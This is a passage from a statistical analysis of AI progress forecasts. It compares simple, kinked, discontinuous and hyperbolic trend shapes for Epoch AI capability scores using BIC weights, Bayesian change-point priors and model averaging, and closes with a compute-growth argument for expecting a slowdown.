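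BIC gives rough probabilities. If all four shapes are equally likely beforehand, each one's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2).

| Shape | Preferred in resamples | BIC weight | BIC weight with one parameter fewer per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | | 76% | 45% |
| Kinked | 42% | 3% | 36% |
| Discontinuous | 46% | 1% | 7% |
| Hyperbolic | 24% | 20% | 12% |

The last column is there because Epoch AI appears to have counted an extra parameter for each type of break. A kink adds two parameters to a simple trend, the break date and the change in slope, and a discontinuity adds three. The reported BICs and p-values are consistent with each other only if Epoch AI counted three and four. A larger penalty for a searched break date can be justified, since searching improves the fit more than estimating an ordinary parameter does. But the choice of count changes the kinked trend's weight from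 3% to 36%, so these weights are not much more robust than the frequencies.

#### A prior on the break

A Bayesian change-point model puts priors on whether the trend has a break and on the date and size of any break. The posterior averages over all the possible dates instead of keeping only the best-fitting one.

This analysis of the seven ECI scores gives a break a prior probability of 50%, split equally among the five dates. The change in slope has a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points a quarter, and the scatter is fixed at 1.05 points. The scores are then 1.4 times as probable with a kink in December 2024 as with no break. Averaging over all five dates reduces this ratio to 0.67, which lowers the probability of a break from 50% to 40%. The scores are therefore weak evidence against any break, although the search had found evidence for a slowdown.

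The probability of a break depends on the width of the prior for its size. It is 49% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points a quarter and 16% with 10 points. A very wide prior lowers the probability because it puts most of its weight on enormous changes that the data rule out. Researchers should therefore choose the width carefully and report the result for more than one.

#### Averaging the forecasts

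Model averaging avoids having to pick one shape. The combined forecast is

p(future | data) = Σ (weight of shape) × p(future | shape, data)

where the weights are the posterior probabilities of the shapes. The interval then includes the disagreement between shapes as well as the uncertainty within each. It works well when the data can tell the shapes apart. When they can't, the posterior weights stay close to the prior ones.

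In Moss's results, the prior therefore largely determines the date. For example, he gives the quadratic and the power law half the weight each, which puts the average date for a 125-year horizon at about March 2030. With 80% on the straight line and 10% on each of the other two, the average is January 2032. Under the straight line, a crossing before June 2031 has only about a 2.5% probability, so almost all the probability of an earlier date comes from the weight on the accelerating shapes. If the S-curve gets a quarter of the weight, there is nearly a 25% probability that the crossing never happens, and the average date is undefined.

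The same thing happens within a single shape. Suppose one researcher expects no curvature in the ECI and another expects mild acceleration, so their priors for c are centred on 0 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the scatter treated as known, their central forecasts for March 2028 are 183.6 and 193.7, a difference of about nine months of progress at the fitted pace. The seven scores are weak evidence for choosing between these views, since they are only about 1.6 times as probable under a straight line as under the second researcher's curve.

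Better evidence about the trend's shape has to come from outside the series, and some exists for compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, while training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. If both rates continued and training runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of the world's AI chips would eventually double every year. If the largest run then used 5% of the chips, the largest run a little over four years later would need all of them. A forecaster who extends the 5x trend that far should give substantial weight to a slowdown, even though a straight line fits the past well.
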